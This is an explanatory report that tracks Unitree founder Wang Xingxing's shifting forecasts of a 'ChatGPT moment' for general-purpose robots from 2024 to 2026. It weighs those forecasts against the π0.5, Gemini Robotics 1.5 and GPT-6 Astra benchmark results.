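# Wang Xingxing's forecasts for general-purpose robots and a "ChatGPT moment" in embodied AI

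## 2024: a general robot model by the end of 2025

Wang Xingxing is the founder and chief executive of Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Since 2024 he has made several forecasts of when robots will become general-purpose, able to do most everyday tasks on request in unfamiliar places. He calls that point the "ChatGPT moment" of embodied AI, after the chatbot that in late 2022 showed the public how much one language model could do. In April 2024 he expected at least one company to reach an earlier step, a fairly general AI model for robots, by the end of 2025.

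### Wang and Unitree

Wang comes from the coastal city of Ningbo and founded Unitree in 2016, when he was 26. Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, traces Wang's interest in robots to seeing Marc Raibert's MIT experiments on television at age ten. As a first-year engineering student in 2009, he built a small two-legged robot for about 200 yuan (about $30). His master's project was a low-cost robot dog, XDog. In an August 2025 speech, published in English in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025), he recalled that XDog had cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan to develop and that he had started Unitree with the prize money it won in a Shanghai competition.

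Robot dogs still brought in 65% of Unitree's revenue in 2024, according to TMTPost's *AI Has the Power to Transform Robotics* (2025). Its humanoid business has grown quickly since, and it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market by Campbell's count. Its best seller is the G1, a small humanoid from 2024 with a base price of 99,000 yuan (about $14,000). 千龙网's *宇树科技王兴兴：行业竞争惨烈，害怕浪费每一天* (2026) puts total production of the G1 at 10,000 to 20,000 by October 2026. In August 2026, Yin reported in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing says robot firm will explore broader range* that Unitree's share offering in Shanghai would make it China's first listed humanoid maker. Wang therefore has a commercial interest in his forecasts coming true.

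For years he refused to build humanoids. The 2009 robot had persuaded him that they were too hard, technically and commercially, and when an investor asked whether Unitree would ever make one, he said it never would. He explained why in the April 2024 interview, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. Engineers had to write equations for a robot's movements and solve them to find a path for the joints. When the surroundings changed, the equations often stopped holding and engineers had to write new ones, until there was more code than people could maintain. An anonymous robotics PhD who annotated the interview under the name "KL Divergence" confirms that almost the whole field then thought humanoids were hopeless.

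Wang changed his mind because of AI, and customer demand made him move sooner. Reinforcement learning replaced the equations. In this method, a robot gains points for staying upright and loses them for falling, and it learns to walk by trial and error as rewarded actions become more likely. Wang estimated that this cut the time needed to get a humanoid walking from one or two years to a month. In 2022 customers began ordering humanoids from Unitree and paying deposits, though it had none to sell. Unitree started work in early 2023, and its first model, the H1, took just over six months. KL Divergence gives more of the credit to years of slow progress in batteries and electric motors, which by about 2020 had made a light and strong enough humanoid possible. Wang has since called his late turn to AI his biggest regret, and in October 2026 he said he had believed in it too little.

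### Embodied AI and its models

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. A robot that walks well may still be unable to load a dishwasher, and one that has learned to do so in one kitchen may fail in another. Researchers use "generalization" to mean success with objects, places and tasks that were not in the training. A general robot model would be one AI model that can perform many tasks, and ideally control many robot bodies, without separate programming for each.

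Much of the work towards a general robot model uses vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink", and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually train it on recorded demonstrations, adjusting it until it assigns a high probability to the recorded movements. A world model instead predicts how a scene will change, for example by generating a video of a glass sliding off a table after being pushed. A robot can use such predictions to choose its actions. In a talk reported by the trade newspaper CENA (2026), Wang He, founder of the Chinese robot company Galbot, said that VLA models can learn only from data in which the robot's actions are labelled. World models can learn from huge amounts of video, he said, but they don't learn how far each joint should turn.

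### The April 2024 interview

Wang made the forecast in April 2024, in an interview with the Chinese outlet Titanium Media, about twenty months before the end of 2025. Many foreign readers first saw it in February 2025, after he had sat in the front row at President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders. Titanium Media published its own English version that month as *General-Purpose Large Models for Robots Will be Achieved by Yearend* (Sun, 2025), a headline that made the forecast seem to cover only ten months.

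Wang argued that language models such as ChatGPT work on text and cope badly with a robot's surroundings, and that nobody had yet built a large model for robots. Company videos of robots picking out plates did not impress him, because no data showed what would happen if the plate were replaced with an apple. He still expected at least one company in the world to have a "relatively general-purpose" robot model by the end of 2025, and thought it might come sooner. He hoped Unitree would build it but considered an American company more likely.

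When the interviewer asked what such a model would be, Wang said the robot would move well over most terrain and might beat humans at speed, jumping or crossing obstacles. It would also do many factory tasks that nobody had programmed by hand, learning by itself after a little teaching. Elsewhere in the interview, he said such a model should work in robots of any shape. He did not give a success rate or a number of tasks.

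Wang was optimistic mainly because of end-to-end learning, in which one model takes in images and outputs joint trajectories, without hand-written rules or a separate image-recognition stage. He said delicate work with a robot hand is very difficult by traditional methods, so he advised against using them. Once someone found a good model structure, he argued, the rest would be a matter of data and computing power. He also argued that no law of nature rules out such a model. Room-temperature superconductors may be physically impossible, but intelligence is all around us, and some crows even use tools. He thought hardware could catch up quickly, with mass production running within a few months to a year given enough money and overtime.

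Wang's arguments from nature and from hardware show that general robots are possible and that factories would not delay them for long, but they give no reason to expect the model in 2025 rather than 2035. The date depends on end-to-end learning, and his argument there is incomplete. Later in the same interview, he named pairing humanoids with AI models as the biggest open technical question and admitted that he had no definitive answer.

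Wang said the model might not appear by the end of 2025 and could take three to five years, depending on humanity's collective luck. Without Einstein, he said, somebody else would probably have found the same theories, but perhaps decades later. Sun's version has "or even longer" after the three to five years, but ChinaTalk's does not. Counted from April 2024, the latest date for the model is therefore somewhere between 2027 and 2029 in ChinaTalk's version, while Sun's sets no latest date.

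In the same interview, Wang made a separate, longer-range forecast that events in 2025 could not confirm or refute. He said humanoids could remake every industry "within our lifetime". Governments might send 100,000 of them to build a city, and robots might build ever smaller robots, down to the size of a cell. Asked whether people now alive would see this, he answers "Absolutely" in ChinaTalk's translation but says only that it is "entirely possible" in Sun's.

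The annotators were less enthusiastic. Angela, who writes for ChinaTalk, called Wang optimistic and said much depended on what counted as success. A robot model needs large datasets of vision, sound, touch and motion, which take time and capital to collect or synthesize. Wang had said that methods for addressing the data problem existed, but he did not name them. Angela also noted that his date matched the Chinese government's goal of mass-producing humanoids by 2025. KL Divergence did not comment on the date but described Unitree's humanoids as cheap, easy to use and "not particularly advanced or capable", which is consistent with Wang's guess that someone else would build a general robot model first.

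### The general robot models of 2025

Two models from 2025 have a fair claim to be what Wang was waiting for. The American start-up Physical Intelligence presented one of them in April. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained a single VLA model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms with wheeled robots that have two arms and simple grippers. The model splits each decision in two:

$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$

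Here $o$ is the input from the cameras and joints, and $\ell$ is the instruction, such as "clean the bedroom". The last factor is the probability of choosing a smaller step $\hat{\ell}$, such as "pick up the pillow". The factor before it is the probability of a short sequence of movements $a$, given that step. One network computes both probabilities.

About 400 hours of the training data showed mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including images and text from the web and data from other kinds of robots. The team then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the data, where they put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. The robots succeeded consistently, often at tasks that took two to five minutes. An experiment in mock homes shows more clearly how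 far the model generalized. Performance generally rose as the team trained on more locations, and with 104 of them the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

It still had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Black and colleagues add that it follows only fairly simple instructions and has little memory, which matters for jobs that involve several rooms.

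Google DeepMind's model came in the autumn. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2025) ran one VLA model on two different two-armed robots and a humanoid, Apollo, without extra training for each body, and created a benchmark of 230 tasks. Some skills carried over between robots, so the humanoid could do things that only another robot's training data had covered. For long jobs, such as packing a suitcase, the team added a second model to do the planning. The two models together often scored near 80% on eight such jobs, while the VLA model alone scored at most 44%. These progress scores give credit for partial work. In one of the shorter tests, hanging a hat on a hook, a robot earned half marks for only grasping the hat. The pair's total failure rate in the long jobs was 22%, and the team rated the model's dexterity as no better than the previous generation's.

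Both results support Wang's bet on learning over hand-written rules, but they conflict on his further view that one model should do everything. Black and colleagues found that their single network outperformed a version with GPT-4 as planner, and even one in which a human expert chose the steps. By contrast, Google's system performed much better with a separate planner.

If "relatively general" means one model that can do many household tasks in homes that were not in its training data, without separate programming for each task, π0.5 fulfilled the forecast eight months early. Its makers are American, as Wang had thought likely.

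The forecast failed by Wang's own description, however, because neither team showed the mobility he had asked for. π0.5 rolls on wheels, and Google tested object handling. The robots that could dance and fight used other software. Unitree's dancers at the Spring Festival Gala in January 2025 followed fixed sequences, which Wang called an older generation of technology. Better-than-human speed came after the deadline, in August 2026, when Unitree claimed 12.66 metres per second and a two-metre standing jump for a new humanoid, according to TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026). In November 2026, Wang announced that two robots had fought with full autonomy, using an end-to-end world model to turn live images into decisions. He said the work was from the previous month or two, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting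 is less entertaining than before* (2026).

The factory half of the description is harder to judge because "a little teaching" is vague. Gao Jiyang, another speaker in CENA's report of August 2026, said that a robot still needed about ten hours of additional training for one long task, and that the industry hoped to cut this to one hour in 2027. He said robots worked at 70 to 80% of human speed and were reliable to the centimetre but not yet to the millimetre. Ten hours, about one long shift, is arguably not much, but it covered only a single task, and this was eight months after Wang's date.

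The strict reading seems fairer, since Wang gave the description when asked what he meant. He missed the end-of-2025 date, but the three to five years he gave as a hedge have not yet passed.

Wang himself did not claim that his forecast had come true. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*, reported that in August 2025 he still placed the breakthrough one to five years ahead. In September he called getting AI to do real work "still a barren desert". On 12 December, 纯钧 (2025), in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"或在未来一两年到来*, reported that he expected the ChatGPT moment within another one or two years. That moment is a higher bar than a "relatively general" model, so he was not strictly retracting his 2024 forecast, but he clearly did not think the models of 2025 had achieved the breakthrough that mattered to him.

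## 2025: one to five years, with the AI model as the bottleneck

During 2025 Wang stopped forecasting a "relatively general" model and began forecasting the ChatGPT moment. His widest range, given in August, was one to five years, and by December he had narrowed it to one or two. He also changed what he meant by "ChatGPT moment", so his forecast dates changed less than they appear to in headlines.

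### February and June

Wang's first forecast of the year came just after the February meeting with Xi. 战 (2025), in *民营企业座谈会上,90后的他为何“出圈”?*, quotes him as expecting AI humanoids to reach "a new order of magnitude" by the end of the year. He said that if things went well, basic uses in services and industry could begin in 2026 or 2027, with home use a little later. CGTN's *Unitree Robotics CEO on AI-driven humanoid robot evolution* (2025) described the year-end step as "a significant leap in development". Wang named no task that robots would master by the end of the year, so nobody can check that part of the forecast.

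In June, Wang said in Xinhua's *Unitree Robotics shares vision for China's robot revolution* (2025) that robots would gain "generalized capabilities" within a year or two, for commercial and household jobs such as tidying rooms and delivering items. He also said that the ChatGPT moment, when robots "truly enter workplaces and homes", still required some time. These remarks seem to conflict unless the first is about what a robot can do and the second about how many people use one. *Humanoid robots not ready for their 'ChatGPT moment'* (Ngo, 2025) quoted both but based its headline on the second. At the Summer Davos meeting that week, Wang again said mainstream use would take time because the technology had to match market demand (Zhang, *Humanoid Robots Will Go Mainstream When Tech Meets Demand, Unitree CEO Says*).

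By August he was using "ChatGPT moment" for the capability alone.

### The August speech

On 9 August Wang spoke at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. He said the "ChatGPT moment" would come when a robot could enter an unfamiliar room and, after a simple command, take a bottle of water to someone or tidy up. In Geopolitechs' translation, he put this at "1-3 years if fast" and three to five at the latest. That gave a range from August 2026 to August 2030.

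Journalists reported the forecast in several ways. Liu and Qiao combined its faster and slower estimates into "one to five years". Zhang's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (2025) gives the slower estimate in the headline and the faster one in the text. tech360.tv's *China’s Unitree Predicts Robotics’ ‘ChatGPT Moment’ Within Two Years* (2025), a rewrite of a South China Morning Post story, quotes Wang as saying "in the next year or two, or maybe two to three years", but its headline uses only the first range. KrASIA's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics* gives two to three years as the fastest case, three to five as the slowest, and no more than ten for the whole wave.

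Some of these differences probably came from Wang himself, who gave interviews at the conference as well as a speech. He told NetEase that robots doing substantial human work were two to three years away if things moved quickly, and maybe three to five if not, which is much the same timeline as KrASIA reports. He thought governments might then tax companies for every robot they made. He was more cautious with the People's Daily, saying only that "notable progress" might come in three to five years (Dou, 2025, *Unitree founder Wang Xingxing to People's Daily*).

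Geopolitechs' introduction gives another range, two to five years, which Wang gave in the speech for his list of engineering priorities. It also places the speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a different event held in Shanghai in July (China Daily, *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng*, 2025). The robot conference closed in Beijing on 12 August (Beijing Municipal Government, *World Robot Conference 2025 Concluded with Impressive Results*, 2025).

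Wang based his dates on an analogy. He said robotics was where language AI had been one to three years before ChatGPT, when everyone could see the direction but nobody had made it work. This is circular, because nobody can place a field one to three years before a breakthrough until the breakthrough has come. His own record gave him a somewhat better argument. He told Dou that six months earlier he had thought robot fighting matches were at least one or two years away, and Unitree managed them in a few months. But the fighting robots had human operators and chained together 15 to 20 learned movements, so their fast progress is little evidence of progress on tasks like fetching an unfamiliar bottle from an unfamiliar kitchen.

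### November and December

On 5 November, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, Wang admitted that robot models were progressing slightly more slowly than people had imagined, though still very fast. But he still hoped that Unitree or another laboratory would reach the ChatGPT moment in 2026 or 2027, according to 环球网's *王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活”* (2025). His August forecast had extended to August 2030, and he gave no technical reason for shortening it. He repeated that luck would play a part.

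He expressed this as a hope in November and as something closer to a forecast in December, when he again gave one or two years on state television. He had also given one or two years in June for tidying rooms and delivering items, so the five years he allowed in August look like the exception.

None of these dates was for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Wang told Dou that general AI and robots together could change society more than steam engines or electricity had, but he didn't say when.

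### From a bottle of water to the 80/80 test

In August Wang illustrated the ChatGPT moment with single errands, which varied with the audience. In Liu and Qiao's account, the robot hands water to one particular person in a large seated group. In KrASIA's, someone in a hall full of humanoids stops one and gives it an order. Wang told NetEase he would like to send a robot out to buy food when he couldn't find any at the venue. He didn't say how often the robot would have to succeed at any of these errands.

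In November he added a pass mark. A robot should complete about 80% of the tasks people gave it, by speech or text, in a setting it had never seen, with no prior training there and with unfamiliar objects. He called the idea simple and perhaps not accurate. In December he added a second figure, creating what this report calls the 80/80 test. The robot had to reach 80% success in 80% of unfamiliar settings, from spoken instructions alone. 纯钧 reported that he saw no need for 100%, because a robot that passed would already have shown that its abilities were general.

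Wang's wording has kept changing. He used both figures in a March 2026 speech quoted in IT之家's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快两三年内到来* (2026). In August 2026, according to CENA, he asked for about 80% of everyday tasks in *any* unfamiliar setting. In October he returned to 80% of unfamiliar settings but spoke of "main tasks", as 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026) reported.

The second 80% makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a robot completes exactly 80% of its tasks in four settings out of five, and a share $q$ of them in the fifth. Its overall success rate is

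$S = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times q$

If a robot fails every request in the fifth setting, $q$ is zero and $S$ is 64%. It could therefore fail more than a third of all requests and still pass, whereas the November version requires 80% success in any new setting.

Even in the settings where it does well, such a robot would often fail at least one of its owner's requests in an evening. If each request succeeds 80% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that three requests all succeed is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. If the robot fails completely in one of every five unfamiliar homes, the chance in an unfamiliar home picked at random drops to about 41%.

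For engineers, though, an 80% success rate is demanding. Fetching water takes roughly five steps: find the bottle, walk to it, grasp it, find the person and hand it over. For the whole errand to succeed 80% of the time, each step must succeed about 95.6% of the time ($0.8^{1/5}$), or fail about once in 23 tries. If tidying a room means putting away twenty objects and one mistake spoils the job, the robot must handle each object correctly 98.9% of the time. A robot that notices when it drops a bottle and picks it up again can be less reliable at each step.

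"80% of tasks" is also ambiguous. In November, Wang used the figure both as a share of tasks and as a success rate. A robot that does eight chores out of ten perfectly and can't do the other two would score 80%, and so would one that does all ten but succeeds at each only four times in five. The first robot is much more useful, because its owner soon learns what not to ask for.

He has also not published a list of tasks, a time limit or a number of trials, or said who would judge the result and whether a person could step in to help. With no time limit, a robot that takes twenty minutes to bring a glass of water would technically pass. A company could also pick favourable tasks and announce that it had reached the ChatGPT moment if there were no outside judge.

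### Wang's case against current models

Wang began his technical argument in August by saying that robot bodies, including dexterous hands, were already good enough, a view Xinhua (2025) also reported. In June, however, he had said that large-scale deployment needed breakthroughs in both hardware and software. The two statements are consistent only if "good enough" means able to do the tasks, but not yet cheap or durable enough to sell by the million. He still wanted lower costs, longer lifespans and higher reliability.

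He also conceded that a robot can't carry much computing power. Its size and battery limit it to about 100 watts at peak, which he compared to a few smartphones. He proposed putting servers inside the factory and connecting the robots to them. The servers have to be close by, because a robot in Beijing that relied on a computing centre in Shanghai would react too late.

If robots' bodies are adequate, the AI must be holding them back, and Wang blamed the design of the models more than their training data. Companies were recording real robots, running simulations and building special facilities to collect data. He thought this effort was misplaced because existing models could not use the data well. He suggested to KrASIA that a well-designed model might do well with a limited amount of high-quality data.

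He was harshest about VLA models. He called their architecture "relatively dumb" and said they struggled with data from real-world interaction. Unitree itself was adding reinforcement learning to VLA models to improve their performance on specific tasks, but he did not think that would be enough.

Wang preferred world models. In 2024 Unitree had trained a model to generate a video of a robot doing a task, such as tidying a room, and had then used the video to control a real robot. He thought this approach might get results sooner than VLA models, and he pointed to Genie 3, a world model that Google had just released. Generating video takes many graphics processors, but Wang said the video only has to be good enough to drive the robot's actions.

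His last complaint was that a robot that learns one skill by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, has to start from scratch on the next, whereas further training of a language model builds on what it already knows. Language models had improved predictably as companies spent more on training, a pattern called a scaling law, and Wang wanted the same for reinforcement learning in robots. This is probably the most useful part of his case, because it helps explain why his company, whose robots danced and fought so well, had made much less progress with housework.

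The argument also suits Unitree. The company sells hardware, and Wang admitted that its AI team could not match the scale of those at the big AI companies. If robot hardware is already good enough and clever design matters more than resources, Unitree is in a strong position. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine the counterarguments closely.

### The case for data

Many people in the industry think data is a bigger bottleneck than the model. At a conference in September, Pang Jiangmiao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said good real-world data was critical to progress, TMTPost reported. Su Yang, co-founder of the robotics company Lingxin Qiaoshou, said such data was expensive to collect from real machines but would come much faster with millions of them in use. The problem is circular, since few customers will buy robots until the data has made them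 useful.

At the Hongqiao forum, two other speakers argued that the data also had to be compatible. Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, pointed to Tesla's seven million cars, which share one sensor layout and collect data in a standard way, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*. Leng Xiaokun, chairman of Leju Robotics, said usable large models would be nearly impossible if every company recorded data in its own format. In March 2026, Wang Xiaogang said the industry had about 100,000 hours of data in total. His company was aiming for 10 million hours by the end of 2027, according to GMT8 Press' *It will take another two years for humanoid robots' Chat GPT moment* (2026).

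Experiments on π0.5, Physical Intelligence's household model, partly support both sides. The model improved when it was trained on data from more locations, with no change to its design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that data is a distraction. But its design also lets it learn a lot from web pages and other kinds of robots, so scarce data goes further, much as Wang would argue.

In September, Wang softened his August position to one that is easier to defend. He said he had never meant that data was unimportant, only that the industry paid too little attention to models, and he called both "core problems".

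Wang still has a good reply to the shortage of robot recordings, which is that the world models he prefers can learn from ordinary video. The weakness of this approach is in turning pictures into movement. A video of a hand holding an egg doesn't show how hard the fingers press, so some data on touch and movement must still come from real machines or good simulations. By October 2026 Wang himself was saying that the biggest remaining challenge was matching a model's inputs and outputs to a real robot.

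Part of the disagreement over VLA models is about what the term covers. Chen Jianyu, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Robotera, defended them at the same August conference. In *对话星动纪元陈建宇* (李, 2025), he defines VLA to include any robot that sees, understands language and acts, and treats world models as a development within that family. By that definition, Wang Xingxing was proposing a better VLA model. Wang Xiaogang shared the doubts about VLA but called for different data, rather than the different model Wang Xingxing wanted. In TMTPost's *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (2025), he argued that models trained on internet data and robots' own recordings would never become general, and that they should learn from how people interact with their surroundings.

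### Shipments after a breakthrough

In August 2025 Wang also forecast that humanoid shipments could keep doubling every year on existing technology, and that with a technical breakthrough, companies might ship hundreds of thousands or even millions of robots in a single year within the next two to three years. Zhang's August headline said annual shipments "May Hit 1 Million" without mentioning the need for a breakthrough.

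Doubling every year would almost reach the lower end of Wang's breakthrough forecast by the end of his three years. Unitree's roughly 5,500 humanoids in 2025 were the most of any company, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and a little over a quarter of the world market, which puts the total at about 20,000. Annual doubling would give 40,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 and 160,000 in 2028, but would not reach a million a year until 2031. Unitree's own plans were in line with the steady part of the forecast. It expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, TechNode (2026) reported, roughly two to four times its 2025 figure.

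Sales can grow this fast without a breakthrough because most buyers in 2025 did not need a robot that could work unsupervised. Wang listed research, education, displays and simple industrial jobs as the early markets, and told NetEase it was unrealistic to expect much practical value from a humanoid in a home or factory yet. Only sales in the millions would suggest that customers had found robots able to do ordinary work.

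## 2026: from as much as ten years to one or two

In December 2025, Wang expected the ChatGPT moment within one or two years, but in a speech in March 2026 he gave two or three years at the fastest. He again said two or three years at a forum in Xi'an on 22 July, according to Guangming Online's *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来* (2026). In August he added a slower scenario of five to ten years. In October he shortened the faster one to one or two years, after a new general-purpose AI model proved surprisingly good at controlling robots.

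| Date in 2026 | Fast case | Slow case | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | two to three years | none | 2028–2029 |
| 22 July | two to three years | none | 2028–2029 |
| 20 August | two to three years | five to ten years | 2028–2036 |
| 12 October | one to two years | none | 2027–2028 |
| 22 October | next year | the year after, or about five years at the latest | 2027–2031 |

Wang gave the last forecast in the table in *王兴兴接受央视采访：物理AI“ChatGPT时刻”最快明年到来* (2026), an interview with 央视财经, the finance channel of China's state broadcaster. The forecast moved his latest date about five years earlier and his earliest date only about one year earlier. Most coverage in October compared the new earliest date with the old one.

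He also spoke that day at Unitree's partner conference in Hangzhou, and reports differ on the timeline he gave. China.com's *王兴兴：最快明年机器人就能整理房间* (2026) gives one year if things go fast and three if they go slowly. 东方财富网's *宇树王兴兴：已看到物理AI被击穿的苗头 最快1到2年后发生* (2026) gives one to two years at the fastest, and the headline of 企业家杂志's *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026) says two or three. The latest report, 央视财经's *酒店洗衣机器人上岗王兴兴预测物理AI明年或迎突破* (2026) of 9 November, repeats the dates from the October interview in almost the same words, so it is probably not a new forecast.

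One of his October remarks is easier to check. 财经网 reported that he thought robots might tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Tidying one room is much less demanding than the 80/80 test, and in June 2025 he had already forecast it for 2026 or 2027.

### The day after the listing

Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The company raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*. The shares rose 460% on the first day, and Unitree's market value at one point reached $66 billion.

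The next day Wang told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that the ChatGPT moment might take as long as ten years. At the same conference a year earlier, he had said it would take five years at most.

Wang said in China Science Daily's *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* (2026) that robots could manage simple assembly, but less efficiently than people, and had to be retrained for each new task. He wanted them to generalize better before Unitree deployed them on a large scale. Baptista, Park and Chen report in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says* that he also said Unitree was "lagging behind" in the practical use of AI models for robots. They quote Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, who found Wang "notably sober" given the mood at the conference. Still, Wang ended his speech by saying that progress would probably be faster than he had estimated.

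### Errors in the last few millimetres

In 2025 Wang had mostly blamed the design of AI models. In March 2026, at the chipmaker Nvidia's GTC conference, he spoke of generalizing across tasks, using data efficiently and making reinforcement learning improve with scale, according to 机器人前瞻's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲：迈过具身智能临界点，还有三道坎* (2026). By August he was mostly blaming the connection between the model and the robot's body.

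He said a robot with enough data from one fixed scene can succeed almost 100% of the time, but its success rate drops sharply if the object or the surroundings change a little. He argued that language models have an easier task because they read and write digital symbols, so almost no information is lost in input or output. A robot has to measure the world, move, and measure again, and each round adds a small error. For example, the camera may show the hand about to close on a cup when the fingers are a few millimetres off, and the grasp fails.

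A simple calculation shows how quickly this could matter. If each round adds an error of size $\epsilon$, then after $n$ rounds the total is

$n\epsilon$ if the errors all point the same way, or about $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ if their directions are random.

With an error of 1 mm per round, the hand is 25 mm off after 25 rounds in the first case and about 5 mm off in the second. Either could be enough to miss a keyhole. A robot can look at its hand and correct itself, so only the errors its sensors miss build up. Those are most likely at the end of a grasp, when the hand blocks the camera and success depends on touch.

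Wang's account leaves a gap, because by his own figures a robot with the same imperfect joints and cameras hardly ever fails in a familiar scene. Training must have taught it to compensate for its errors there. The harder problem is still generalization, because these physical corrections do not carry over to a new cup or table.

### GPT-6 Astra and the October forecast

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two weeks after Wang's speech. It released the model first to a limited group of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra is a general model that works with text and images. OpenAI did not build it specifically for robots, but engineers soon found that it could choose a robot's movements as well as plan its tasks.

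On 12 October, at the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai, Wang said Unitree had tried the model on various robots with very good results. He then gave his forecast of one or two years. *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (胡, 2026) quotes him as saying that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, "may" break straight through the problem of embodied AI. 澎湃新闻's *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (2026) paraphrases this as "very likely", which is stronger than the words 胡 quotes. At the fair, Wang also admitted that he had believed in AI too little. Ten days later he added that perhaps only a few thousand people in the world understood what the most advanced models could do.

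At the partner conference, Wang showed some of Unitree's trials, in which a G1 humanoid running GPT-6 cleaned its brushes while painting, played Chinese chess and gomoku (five in a row), and found its way around an unfamiliar indoor space. He said the team had only written prompts for the model, without extra training or complicated programs. China.com gives no success rates. Wang thought GPT-6 had solved part of planning and navigation, but he said physical contact was still a problem. He said picking up a small object was fairly easy, but assembling precision parts was hard.

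The 虎嗅网 commentary *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the new date. Robot companies used to collect data and train models for each job themselves. A general model can already recognize a cup and divide a task into steps, so the robot company only has to train it to control a particular body. Robots can then improve each time a company like OpenAI releases a better model, and Unitree doesn't control when that happens.

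### Astra in the RoboDojo tests

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. They ran each task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 trials, without training Astra for any of the tasks. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the arms, then chose where to move one or both hands. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements, and Astra saw the result before choosing again.

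Astra completed 22.48% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.88% with the same setup. The best of 40 dedicated robot models, DM0.5, completed 19.34%. Zhang and colleagues helped Astra by giving it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the dedicated models did not get.

Success rates varied widely by task. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no dedicated model got above 5%. It built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best dedicated model, and in one trial it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It succeeded 4% of the time on the tasks that required precision.

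Another experiment is relevant to Wang's theory of accumulated error. The team took eight pick-up tasks that Astra had solved and shifted every movement by a random distance, 10 cm on average. Astra still solved three of them, and it solved six when the team mirrored the camera images. It can evidently cope with some large errors, but it does much worse when a task requires accuracy to within a few millimetres, as Wang would expect.

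Some of that weakness came from the way researchers connected the model to the robot. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) let Astra write short programs that moved the arms, checked the result and tried again if something went wrong. On RoboDojo, its average rose to 51.6% and its success on precision tasks to 37.3%. They also gave Astra a tool for locating objects and let it reason for longer, so the programs may not account for all of the improvement.

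Dedicated models improved quickly too. On 10 September the best one on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3%, and by 9 October a new entry, VPP2, had reached 32.3%.

| Success on RoboDojo (%) | Astra, direct control | DM0.5 | Astra, writing programs | VPP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 | 45.8 | 29.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
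| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 63.0 | 55.6 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 64.0 | 4.1 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 51.6 | 32.3 |

VPP2 is a world-action model, which predicts what the cameras will see as well as what the robot should do. Its lead gives some support to Wang's preference for world models over VLA models, although the best VLA model was only about four points behind.

The two kinds of model can also work together. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paired Astra with π0.5, the household model from 2025, on ten RoboDojo tasks. π0.5 generated a sequence of movements, and Astra either used the first part or substituted a short correction. Together they succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 26% for Astra alone and about 16% for π0.5 in published results. Astra supplied 14.4% of the movements. On simpler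 one-armed tasks, however, Astra did slightly better without π0.5.

These results give Wang a good reason to have moved his date. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra was large, and researchers then more than doubled Astra's score in about a month without a new model. But in his remark about GPT-7, Wang projects that jump forward to a model nobody has tested on a robot. GPT-7 would also have to improve most at physical contact, where Astra improved least.

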